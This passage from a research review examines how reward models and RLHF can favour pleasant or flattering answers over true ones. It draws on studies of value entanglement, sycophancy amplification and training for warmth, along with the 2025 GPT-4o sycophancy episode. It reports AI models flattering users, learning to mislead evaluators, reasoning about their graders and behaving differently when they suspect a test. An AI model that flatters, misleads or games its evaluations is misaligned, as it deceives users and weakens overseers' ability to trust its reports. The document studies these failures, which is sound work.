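| "It wasn't terrible" | −1.9 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| "It was amazing" | −3.9 | 2.9 | −2.0 | −1.1 | −2.2 |

Adding the appearance term changes the speaker's best option from the blunt truth to saying that the poem wasn't terrible, which tells the friend less but signals both honesty and kindness.

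The 202 participants in the experiment behaved much like this. They read scenarios in which Bob asks Ann about his work, and chose what Ann would say from "terrible", "bad", "good", "amazing" and their negations. When Ann wanted to be both informative and kind about something bad, they chose more negations than when she had only one of these goals. The researchers compared seven versions of the model, and the data supported the one with all three terms at least 50,000 times more strongly than the next best. Kindness had a fairly low weight even when Ann's goal was to make Bob feel good, at 0.31 compared with 0.44 for appearance.

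If raters want a chatbot to speak as they would, they may prefer vague bad news to a blunt truth or a cheerful lie. Yoon and colleagues didn't test this, because their participants decided what a speaker would say, not which reply a listener would prefer. The eight fixed replies are also a limitation, which *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) notes for models of this kind. People writing freely can soften a criticism in many other ways, such as praising one good line in the poem.

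In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fitted the same model to language models' choices in these scenarios, using a scale of one to five stars. They first tested commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. When told to make someone feel good rather than inform them, all three companies' models put less weight on informing and more on appearance, and they generally changed their behaviour more than people given the same goal.

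The researchers then trained two open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, on two preference datasets. HH-RLHF includes labels for harmlessness, while UltraFeedback uses an AI's ratings on criteria that include truthfulness and honesty. They used Proximal Policy Optimization and direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. With either method, HH-RLHF led to a higher weight on kindness and UltraFeedback to a higher weight on informing. The difference in kindness was clearer with direct preference optimization.

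We would expect this if harmlessness labels favoured pleasant answers, but the two datasets differ in many other ways, including who did the rating. HH-RLHF also contains helpfulness labels, and the experiment doesn't separate them from the harmlessness labels. The experiment also provides little evidence about reward models, because a single reward model, ArmoRM, scored the answers for both datasets in the runs with Proximal Policy Optimization. Any difference between the datasets in those runs must have come from their prompts or from an earlier stage, in which the models learned to imitate the chosen answers.

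The starting model also seemed to matter more than the dataset. Whichever dataset the researchers used, Qwen put more weight on informing than Llama did, and further training did not make the two models converge.

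## How pretrained models mix moral, factual and other kinds of value

A reward model starts out as a language model, which has already learned a lot about good and bad from its training text. If that language model has trouble distinguishing true reports from welcome ones, the reward model may inherit the confusion before it is trained on any human ratings. The closest evidence concerns grammar and prices rather than truth.

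### Rating the grammar of good and bad deeds

*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tests whether language models distinguish moral goodness from good grammar and from monetary value. The researchers wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from donating a kidney to a stranger to attacking a crowded venue. Each sentence has four versions, ranging from no grammatical errors to four or more. A second set pairs the same actions with objects in four price brackets. For example, the kidney donor notices the nurse's watch, which may be a $25 Casio or a Patek Philippe costing tens of thousands of dollars. Each set has 68 sentences, and the morality of the action is unrelated to the grammar in the first set and to the price in the second.

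People had no trouble with this. One group rated the first set for morality and another rated it for grammar, both on a scale from −10 to 10, and the correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.05. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.)

The language models also rated morality much as people did, but in many of them a sentence's morality affected its other ratings. Qwen2.5 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult", although the sentence has no errors and people rated its grammar 8.22. It gave 9.29 to a sentence that begins "I used my retirement saving to fund clean water projects", although "saving" should be "savings" and people rated the sentence 4.95.

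The table shows how closely some of the models' ratings followed the quality they were asked about and how closely they followed morality.

| Model | Grammar ratings: grammar | Grammar ratings: morality | Price ratings: price | Price ratings: morality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
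| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

Qwen2.5 7B's rating of an object's price depended more on whether someone nearby was behaving well than on what the object cost. The influence was one-way, since neither bad grammar nor a cheap watch lowered the model's rating of how moral an action was.

The strongest closed models kept morality, grammar and price apart. In two small closed models, GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, morality affected price ratings but not grammar ratings. In GPT-3.5, a much older model, it affected both. The number of parameters didn't predict the size of the effect across the models tested. Models from the same family tended to behave alike, which suggests that the way developers train them matters more than their size.

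The price test may exaggerate the effect because its prompt asked for the value of "the purchasable good involved in the scenario", and some scenarios involve more than one. One includes both a wall clock and counterfeit cancer medication, and another includes both a Ferrari and the ex-partner's car that the narrator rams. If a model priced the fake medication instead of the clock, it would appear to have lowered the clock's price for moral reasons.

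Cho and colleagues also told the models that showed the effect to think step by step before rating. The effect on grammar ratings then lost statistical significance in all 11 models, and the effect on price ratings did so in 15 of 19. An ordinary reward model outputs its score directly after reading the answer, so in that respect it is more like the small models that give ratings immediately than a chatbot that reasons first.

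### A moral direction inside the model

To find out where the mixing happens, Cho and colleagues looked at the models' activations, the long lists of numbers with which each layer of a model represents the text it is reading. They ran 48 sentences about admirable acts and 48 about terrible ones through a model, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$d = \bar{x}_{\text{good}} - \bar{x}_{\text{bad}}, \qquad p(t) = \hat{d} \cdot x_t$$

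The result $d$ is a direction in the space of activations, and $\hat{d}$ is the same direction scaled to length 1. The number $p(t)$ measures how far the activations $x_t$ of a new sentence $t$ lie along that direction. The researchers used the same method to find a direction for grammar, from grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and one for price, from items such as superyachts and paper airplanes.

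As a check, the positions of 464 scenarios along the moral direction were compared with ratings people had given them in earlier studies. The positions followed those ratings but not unrelated qualities, such as the size of animals.

The directions for morality and grammar overlapped considerably. In one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, the sentences' positions on the two had a correlation of 0.75, although people saw no relationship between the morality and the grammar of the same sentences. The relationship between morality and price changed direction between layers of this model, with a correlation of 0.37 in one layer and −0.80 in a later one.

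A correlation between positions doesn't prove that the moral information causes the mistakes. The researchers therefore changed the activations while the model was making its ratings:

$$x' = x - \gamma\,(\hat{d} \cdot x)\,\hat{d}$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ erases the component along the moral direction. Setting $\gamma = 2$ reverses it, so a sentence the model had placed on the virtuous side moves equally far to the wicked side. Erasing had no reliable effect even on the models' moral ratings, so the main results come from reversing. At the best layer of Qwen2.5 7B, reversing raised the correlation between the price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55. Grammar ratings also became more accurate, and the other two models tested gave similar results. Ratings of unrelated qualities didn't change.

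This result is good evidence that moral information interferes with the other judgements, but the simplest account of the interference doesn't predict it. Suppose a grammar rating is $q + \lambda h$, where $q$ is grammatical quality, $h$ is the morality of the action and $\lambda$ is the amount of leakage. Reversing $h$ gives $q - \lambda h$. Since $q$ and $h$ are unrelated, the new rating correlates with grammatical quality no better than the old one did.

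An improvement makes more sense if only part of the moral information lies along the direction that the researchers found. If that part carries a fraction $f$ of the leakage, what remains after the intervention is

$$\lambda\,(1 - \gamma f)$$

With $f = 0.5$, erasing the direction halves the leakage and reversing it eliminates the leakage. Cho and colleagues suggest that models may store moral information in more than one place, though they didn't establish this.

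### Morality or pleasantness

Abandoning one's children is both wrong and unpleasant. A true report of a café's losses or a patient's tumour is unpleasant but describes nothing immoral, so the important question for reward models is whether unpleasantness alone can lower a rating. *Negative Before Positive* found that language models represent whether news is good or bad, so this information could affect ratings.

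Cho and colleagues tested this with two more sets of sentences about pleasant and unpleasant events with no moral content. For example, the narrator sinks into a hot bath after a cold day or finds a decomposing rat behind a cupboard. As before, the sentences vary in grammar or mention objects at different prices.

Pleasantness had little effect on grammar ratings. Of the 11 models whose grammar ratings had correlated with morality, only the smallest, Gemma 3 4B, also showed a significant correlation with pleasantness. In every model, the correlation with pleasantness was weaker than the correlation with morality.

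The results for price were mixed. Pleasantness correlated significantly with price ratings in 8 of the 19 models whose price ratings had followed morality. In Qwen2.5 7B the correlation was 0.85, higher than the 0.73 for morality, and in GPT-5.4 Nano the two were about equal. The researchers conclude that the mixing mostly reflects moral value, not general pleasantness. That seems fair for grammar, but for price, an unpleasant scene was enough to make some models undervalue a clock on the wall.

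A further test tried to separate morality from pleasantness by pairing bad behavior with good luck, and the reverse. In one scenario, a market trader sells out by noon and keeps the extra money when an old man overpays. In its counterpart, a trader who has sold almost nothing runs after the man to return it. This lowered the correlation between morality and pleasantness only to about 0.6, according to ratings by Claude Opus 4.8, which stood in for human raters. After the researchers adjusted for pleasantness, morality still affected the grammar and price ratings given by Qwen2.5 7B, the only model they report for this test. Both morality and pleasantness therefore seem to influence that model's price ratings.

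If pleasantness leaked into judgements of truth in the same way, it would change the toy score. The reward model would have to work with an estimate of correctness, $\hat{c} = c + \lambda v$, instead of $c$ itself. The score would then be

$$r = a\,(c + \lambda v) + b\,v$$

and in a conflict pair the true answer would lead by

$$a\,(1 - 2\lambda) - 2b$$

Suppose that the raters have no preference for good news ($b = 0$) and that $a$ is still 1.5. A leakage of $\lambda = 0.2$ would reduce the true answer's chance of winning from 82% to 71%. If $\lambda$ were above 0.5, the pleasant falsehood would score higher, and giving correctness more weight would increase its lead. This kind of valence bias would be hard to fix by telling raters to care more about accuracy.

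The value of $\lambda$ for truth is unknown. Cho and colleagues tested grammar and price, and they used language models rather than reward models. Training could also teach a reward model to correct for the leakage if the preference data contains enough pairs in which the truth is unwelcome.

The mixing begins early enough that a reward model could inherit it. The researchers compared three models with versions that had only been pretrained, meaning trained to predict ordinary text, and found overlapping directions in both. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, the overlap was about the same before and after the later training that makes a model follow instructions. That training made more difference elsewhere. In one layer of Mistral Small, the correlation between moral and grammatical positions differed by 1.07 between the two versions, so it must have been positive in one and negative in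 the other.

Cho and colleagues suspect that models mix different kinds of value partly because English uses the word "good" for deeds, sentences and objects alike. They also suspect that later training reinforces the overlap by rewarding many kinds of good answer in the same way. They tested neither explanation, but they did rule out a third explanation, that immoral and ungrammatical sentences get similar ratings because both are rare. Morality still predicted Qwen2.5 7B's grammar ratings after they adjusted for the probability the model assigned to each sentence.

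### Freedom and love

If a reward model can inherit values from its language model, two reward models built on different language models should differ even when trained on the same preference data. In their follow-up to the one-word study, Christian and colleagues found such a difference between two reward models that one developer had trained on the same data, one based on Llama and the other on Gemma. For "the greatest thing ever", the Llama-based model gave its highest scores to forms of "freedom" and the Gemma-based model to forms of "love".

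To see whether this was part of a pattern, the researchers used a psychological dictionary that sorts words into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "ability", concern a person's own goals. Communion words, such as "family" and "friendship", concern relationships. They scored the words with the same ten reward models but expanded the original three questions to 54, half asking for something good and half for something bad.

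Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. Among the ten top-scoring answers to the positive questions, the Gemma models averaged five communion words and no agency words. The Llama models had between three and four communion words and two or three agency words. The pattern reversed for the negative questions, so the models weren't just scoring certain words highly regardless of the question.

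The researchers found the same difference in the underlying language models, including versions with pretraining only. Llama gave agency words a higher probability as answers to the positive questions, and Gemma did the same for communion words. They also found a way to express this difference as a reward. In theory, if developers start with a language model $\pi_1$ and train it against a reward $r$, with a penalty for moving too far from where it began, the best possible result is a model $\pi_2$ with

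$$\pi_2(y \mid x) \propto \pi_1(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\beta$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. Given any two language models, one can therefore work backwards to the reward that would turn the first into the second. Apart from a constant for each prompt and a scaling factor, that reward is

$$\log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)}$$

This formula gives overly large values to words that neither model is likely to use. A word with a probability of one in a trillion in one model and one in a billion in the other gets a reward of 6.9, while a word with probabilities of 10% and 30% gets only 1.1. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied each value by the word's average probability in the two models. This reduces the first word's value to almost zero and the second's to 0.22.

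By this measure, "Freedom" would gain the most from a reward that turned a small Gemma model into a small Llama model, and "Love" would lose more than anything except a formatting mark. The researchers compared 21 pairs of Gemma and Llama models, with up to 70 billion parameters, and "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pair. The gap generally grew with the size of the models.

They trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical data and settings, to measure how much preference data it takes to overcome such a difference. With about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork, the gap between the two was widest at the start, then narrowed and settled about a third of the way through training without closing. With a different dataset, the gap became small after about 100,000 comparisons.

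More data didn't always help. Reward models based on Qwen favoured communion words even more strongly than those based on Gemma, and they still differed from both other families after training on 100,000 comparisons. Two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also differed strikingly from each other. Their training method is designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities, and Christian and colleagues think it may have preserved the model's values too.

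These results show that models already have preferences when preference training starts, which agrees with what Murthy and colleagues found when they trained Qwen and Llama on the same datasets. The results don't show that reward models inherit a valence bias, because freedom and love are both pleasant, and a reward model can prefer either without scoring bad news any lower.

The method measures the difference between two model families, so it would also miss a valence bias they share, such as an equal lean towards good news in Llama and Gemma. Such a shared bias could also be harder to remove than the difference in how the families favour freedom and love. Preference data offers many chances to learn which pleasant things people value most, but probably far fewer to learn that the right answer is sometimes unpleasant.

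### From the average towards the ideal

In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models describe the world as better than it is. They took their method from psychology. When people are asked for the first number that comes to mind for something like daily hours of television, they tend to answer between what they think is average and what they think is ideal.

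The researchers put three questions about each topic to GPT-4: the average amount, the ideal amount, and the first number that came to mind. If the answers are $C_a$, $C_i$ and $C_s$, the drift towards the ideal is

$$\alpha = (C_a - C_s) \times \operatorname{sign}(C_a - C_i)$$

The sign makes $\alpha$ positive when the spontaneous answer lies on the ideal side of the average, whether the ideal is above or below the average. For television, GPT-4 gave an average of 3.36 hours, an ideal of 1.85 and a spontaneous answer of 3.25. So $\alpha$ is 0.11 hours, or about 7% of the distance from the average to the ideal.

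GPT-4's spontaneous answer fell on the ideal side of the average for 24 of 36 topics, which would be unlikely by chance. But GPT-4 tended to give a number close to 3 whatever the question was, and answered 3.7 when asked how many calories a person consumes in a day. The ideal is usually lower than the average for topics such as lies, sugary drinks and exam cheating, so a low number usually lands on the ideal side. A program that always answered 3 would have landed there for 26 of the 36 topics.

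This looks more like a failure to produce realistic numbers than a bias toward the ideal. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) argues that such failures are general. It finds that instruction-tuned models can describe a quantity's distribution but can't draw realistic examples from it one at a time, and it attributes the problem to instruction tuning.

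A second experiment by Sivaprasad and colleagues is more convincing because they controlled both the average and the ideal. They invented a hobby called "glubbing" and gave GPT-4 a list of the hours that 100 people spent on it, with an average of about 45. In one version, they told GPT-4 that glubbing was healthy and that people who did more of it got better grades. In another, they said it was harmful and that people who did more of it got worse grades. They then asked GPT-4 for the first number of glubbing hours that came to mind.

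| What the prompt said | Mean spontaneous answer | Drift towards the ideal, α |
|---|---|---|
| more glubbing is better | 46.7 | 1.7 |
| less glubbing is better | 36.5 | 8.5 |

GPT-4's answer moved down when glubbing was harmful and slightly up when it was healthy, which a general inability to draw realistic numbers can't explain. The drift disappeared when the researchers left out the grades or assigned them at random. When they asked for the average instead, GPT-4 got it about right in both versions, so it hadn't misread the list.

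However, in the healthy version, the request for a "number of glubbing hours" could have meant either how long people glub or how long they should. The prompt GPT-4 received also included doctors' advice to glub as much as possible, so some of the drift may reflect a reasonable reading of the question as being about that advice.

Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues later extended the work to 500 topics and 15 language models. According to their summary in *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), the drift appeared across the models and was stronger in larger ones and in those with instruction training or RLHF. Cho and colleagues, by contrast, found that the strongest closed models they tested kept different kinds of value apart. The two findings may be compatible, because a model can represent the average accurately and still give a more desirable number when the prompt doesn't ask for the average.

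If the later training does strengthen the drift, answers closer to the ideal are more probable in the finished model than in the pretrained one. The formula for the reward between two models then implies that the training acted as if it rewarded those answers. A reward model may not be responsible, because developers also train models to imitate written examples, which may themselves lean towards the ideal.

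The same researchers also tested a case where the drift means giving good news. They had GPT-4 play a doctor and recommend recovery times for patients. Its ideal recovery time was shorter than its average one, and its recommendations fell below the average more often than chance would predict. Patients would be glad to hear they could go home early, but they might not be well enough.

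## What training on such scores does to a model's answers

Reinforcement learning on a biased reward model's scores can turn a rare falsehood into the policy's usual answer, even if the falsehood scores only slightly higher than the truth. The theory behind this is clear, and OpenAI seems to have run into a version of the problem in 2025. But controlled experiments have found smaller changes, and they have mostly studied agreement or warmth rather than good news.

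### How a small lead grows

Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so training tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the policy, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart their probabilities are. A larger $\beta$ makes that distance more costly. The best possible policy has the form given earlier, except that this $\beta$ is the inverse of the earlier one, so each answer's original probability grows in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$. For any two answers, this means that

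$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\beta}\right)$$

In the toy score with $a = 1.5$ and $b = 1$, the false profit answer scores 0.5 higher than the true loss answer. If the starting model tells the café owner the truth 90% of the time, the odds of the false answer start at 1 to 9. Training with $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies those odds by $e^5$, or about 148, which raises them to about 16 to 1. The trained model then gives the false answer 94% of the time.

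| Penalty β | Odds of the false answer multiplied by | False answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 58% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 94% |

The raters behind this score chose the false answer 62% of the time, or odds of about 1.65 to 1. Training multiplies the policy's odds of giving the false answer by 1.65 when $\beta = 1$, and by the tenth power of 1.65 when $\beta = 0.1$. The policy can therefore become far more one-sided than the people who supplied the data.

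Training also makes the true answer more common when that answer scores higher. With $b = 0.5$, the loss answer scores 0.5 higher, and training with $\beta = 0.1$ raises its share from 90% to 99.9%. A moderate change in the valence weight can therefore determine whether training nearly eliminates a falsehood or makes it the standard reply.

Best-of-N sampling has a similar effect without any training. If the false answer always scores higher, the system returns it whenever it appears among the candidates. With 27 candidates, the system also returns the false answer 94% of the time.

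These figures describe the best possible policy, which real training only approaches. The formula also treats each question separately, whereas a real policy uses the same parameters for every question. A habit of reassurance learned on one topic could spread to others, or training on other topics could limit it.

### When training increases agreement

A real policy can word an answer in countless ways, and their scores vary. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* divides the answers to a mistaken user into those that endorse the false belief and those that correct it. The paper proves that the best possible policy endorses the belief more often than the starting model did exactly when

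$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{endorses}\right] > \mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{corrects}\right]$$

where both averages are over the starting model's answers. The proof works for any property that an answer either has or lacks, so it also covers false good news.

When the penalty is heavy, the condition amounts to comparing the two groups' average scores, but when it is light, a few very high scores can outweigh everything else. Suppose that half of the starting model's answers correct the user and all score 1. The other half endorse the belief, and 99% of these score 0 while 1% score 2. Corrections then average 1 and endorsements 0.02. With $\beta = 1$, training reduces endorsements from 50% to 28% of answers. With $\beta = 0.1$, it increases them to more than 99%, although a developer who checked only the average scores would expect a decrease. Nearly all of these endorsements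 are copies of the rare answers that scored 2.

The effect also depends on the starting model's confidence. If the model had told the café owner the truth 99.99% of the time, the 148-fold increase would leave the false answer at about 1.5%. If it had done so 99% of the time, the false answer would reach 60%.

The paper also traces the difference in scores to the raters. If the Bradley–Terry model describes their choices exactly, endorsements have the higher average score when the log-odds of choosing them over corrections are positive on average. Corrections can therefore score higher on average even if raters usually prefer the endorsement in most pairs. For example, if raters choose the endorsement 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 1% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are about −0.28. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the choices poorly, the preference for endorsements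 has to be large enough to outweigh the model's errors.

To see how often real reward models meet the condition, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question, they had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Endorsements averaged a higher score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As N grew, best-of-N sampling produced more endorsements on those questions and fewer on the others.

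The scores favoured corrections on most questions, and stronger selection made the answers to those questions more truthful, which is a more mixed result than the paper's title suggests. The researchers also compared a policy trained with Proximal Policy Optimization with the model it started from, and the trained policy agreed with mistaken users more often. They didn't train any policies themselves, so the selection test is the main evidence that optimizing for the scores makes answers more truthful where the scores favour corrections and less truthful where they don't.

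### Scorers that cannot check the facts

Training magnifies the toy score's weakness on questions where the reward model can barely tell true answers from false ones. With $b = 0.25$ and $a = 1.5$, the true answer scores 1 higher, and the trained policy gives it almost every time. In the earlier hard-question example, where $a$ is only 0.2, training with $\beta = 0.1$ raises the false answer's share from 10% to 69%. The policy is likely to be less sure of such questions too. If it starts by giving the true answer only 60% of the time, it ends up giving the false one 93% of the time.

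A dispute over a well-known experiment shows how much the scorer's information matters. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They reported that training made the models better at convincing human evaluators but no better at the tasks. Other researchers cited this as evidence that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models.

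Critics later examined the code and found that the reward model for the story questions was never given the stories. It received the question, the possible answers and the policy's argument, so it could score the argument only on whether it sounded convincing. The policy received only the first 482 tokens of each story, usually too little to answer the question. When the critics re-ran the original training, the policy learned to choose the same option about 98% of the time, regardless of the question.

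The critics then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model that could read longer texts, and prompted it to reason before answering. Accuracy now rose along with the reward. When they removed the stories from this version, accuracy dropped considerably, but it no longer fell during training as it had in the original experiment. The missing text therefore explains much of the lost accuracy, but the change of model or prompt must also account for some of the original result. The critics re-ran only one of the experiments and did not repeat the tests with human evaluators.

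Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the stories deliberately, because real raters often lack the time to check a long source. They also said that many developers shorten texts this way during training. The critics objected that the paper hadn't mentioned these choices, and that competent developers would treat them as bugs. Both sides accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers, but they disagree about how closely the experiment resembled ordinary practice.

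The experiment corresponds to a toy score with $a$ close to zero for facts in the story, so getting those facts right added little to the policy's reward. It demonstrates that extreme case but doesn't show how often real reward models come close to it. It also didn't vary whether the answers were good or bad news.

### Grading rules that reward kindness

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only weak signs in preference data that raters reward unwarranted agreement. They also tested whether a judge's written instructions could cause such agreement, using an LLM judge instead of a reward model. They began with 3,602 labels from a catalogue of values that AI models had expressed in about 308,000 real conversations, and searched for values that sounded good but might encourage sycophancy.

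First, Claude Sonnet 4 estimated how likely each value was to make a model more sycophantic if a judge gave it too much weight. The researchers then tested 200 of the riskier and more common values by having Claude predict, in 20 scenarios, whether a judge who strongly prioritised the value would prefer the sycophantic or the appropriate answer. From the 50 values most strongly associated with sycophancy, they chose 20 covering a range of themes, including empathy, courtesy and social harmony.

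Claude Opus then wrote a grading rule for each value. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but many of the rules rewarded it. Under the rule for courtesy, a great response "never contradicts or embarrasses the user", and the rule for customer focus penalised answers that put "abstract accuracy" ahead of the user's experience. For comparison, each value also had an opposite rule; the opposite of courtesy, for example, rewarded blunt honesty.

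The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on each rule. For every prompt, the policy wrote eight answers and the judge scored them. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, converts each score $r_i$ into an advantage, which determines how strongly to encourage or discourage that answer:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight scores, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by $\sigma$ can magnify a small bias. If a reward model gave four cheerful answers 2.01 and four plain ones 2.00, the advantages would be about +1 and −1, the same as if the scores had been 4 and 2. Usually the eight answers differ in other ways that affect their scores, which makes a slight bias matter less. But when the answers are otherwise equally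 good, training can reinforce even a very slight preference as strongly as a large one.

After 1,000 steps, the researchers measured how often each model wrongly agreed with users on their SycoDrift test.

| Grading rule | Unwarranted agreement |
|---|---|
| emphasises the value | 39.88% |
| neutral | 37.89% |
| emphasises the opposite | 36.93% |

The gap of 2.95 points between models trained on a value and models trained on its opposite is small, given that some of the rules required the judge to reward agreement with users who were wrong. But for all 20 values, the model trained on the value agreed more. The gap was 0.34 points at step 10, 1.07 at step 250 and 1.66 at step 500, and it was still growing when training ended. Supportiveness produced the largest difference, at almost 6 points.

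The researchers chose these values because they tended to produce sycophancy, so the result doesn't show how often a well-meant grading rule has this effect. When they repeated the training with 20 values selected at random, the gap was positive for some and negative for others. Emphasising "realistic expectations" or "clinical precision", for instance, reduced unwarranted agreement. The experiment also used only one small model, and it measured agreement with users, not whether the models reported bad news accurately.

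### Training models to be warm

A reward model that favours a warm tone might make the policy less accurate even if it never scores a false answer above a true one. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) studied whether warmth has this effect in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, the published version of the study of warm models described earlier.

The researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them more warmly while preserving their meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained five language models to imitate the rewrites. The smallest had 8 billion parameters, and the largest was GPT-4o. This method, supervised fine-tuning, uses no reward model or scores.

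The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of test questions. The increase averaged 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that people often get wrong, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The increase also depended on what else the user said.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| nothing | 7.4 |
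| admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| sadness | 11.9 |
| a false belief | 11.0 |
| a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These averages are more informative than the abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points, which is well above the average increase on plain questions.

To check whether fine-tuning itself had damaged the models, the researchers trained three of them on the same conversations rewritten in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral "cold" style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models' replies were shorter on average, but adjusting for length reduced the effect of warmth only from 7.4 points to 7.0. When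 the researchers instructed three of the original models to be warm instead of fine-tuning them, accuracy often fell too, though the drops were smaller and less consistent.

The controls make it likely that something about the warm style caused the errors, but they don't show that tone alone did. The researchers' definition of warmth included validating language, and some rewrites may have softened corrections as well as wording. The researchers compared only 50 rewrites with the originals. The experiment also provides little evidence about good news. Learning the capital of France wouldn't upset a sad user, so the extra errors with sad users can't simply come from a reluctance to give them bad news.

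Supervised fine-tuning did not train the models to stay accurate, except through whatever facts the rewrites contained. A reward model that also detects errors would penalize them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model. By the weekend, the company could see that the new version flattered users too much. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

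OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and had made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described the training in more detail. The company combines several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

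A small change in how signals are weighted can reverse the direction of training. As an invented example, suppose the main signal scores an honest correction 0.3 higher than a flattering answer, while the signal from users' clicks scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If clicks make up 30% of the total score, the correction leads by 0.06. If they make up 45%, the flattering answer leads by 0.06. With $\beta = 0.1$, a lead of that size multiplies the odds in favor of the leading answer by about 1.8. OpenAI did not publish the real weights or say how much each change had contributed.

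Thumbs-up data may be especially prone to this problem because the person who writes the prompt also rates the answer. A user with a false belief may click thumbs-up because the answer seems right to them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that such ratings produce more sycophantic reward models than ratings from independent people, but does not test this.

Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable user results. The trial was a poor safeguard because OpenAI's measures for such trials include the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that it had just added to training. If people like flattery when they first encounter it, both the training signal and the trial will favour it. None of the evaluations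 OpenAI used to decide on a release tested for sycophancy.

This is the clearest example of the problem in a widely used product, but it mostly concerns agreement with users. According to OpenAI, the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and reinforced their negative emotions. A model that simply favoured pleasant content would have tried to calm or cheer up those users.

### What system cards measure

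After the episode, OpenAI promised to include sycophancy tests in its release process and to treat serious behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch. Developers now report some results of such tests in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but qualifies this by mentioning "wet blanket" responses, which it treats as a separate fault. The name suggests replies that dampen a user's enthusiasm more than the facts justify. Measuring both is sensible, because a model could score better on sycophancy just by becoming more discouraging. But neither measure directly covers a user who has expressed no opinion and needs accurate bad news, such as a café owner who asks whether her figures add up.

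System cards also cover related behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes tests of user wellbeing and finds the model slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model considers in its written reasoning how someone will grade or reward its answer. This could be relevant to valence bias, since a model that thinks about its grader might work out that the grader favours good news.

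Models that recognise tests make all these results harder to interpret. In Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, investigators looked for signs inside the model that it believed it was being tested. In 43% of the transcripts, they linked such a belief to a specific choice the model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little or no indication of how this changed the model's behaviour. If a model flatters people less when it suspects a test, its sycophancy score will understate how much it flatters ordinary users.

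## Tests that separate correctness from pleasantness

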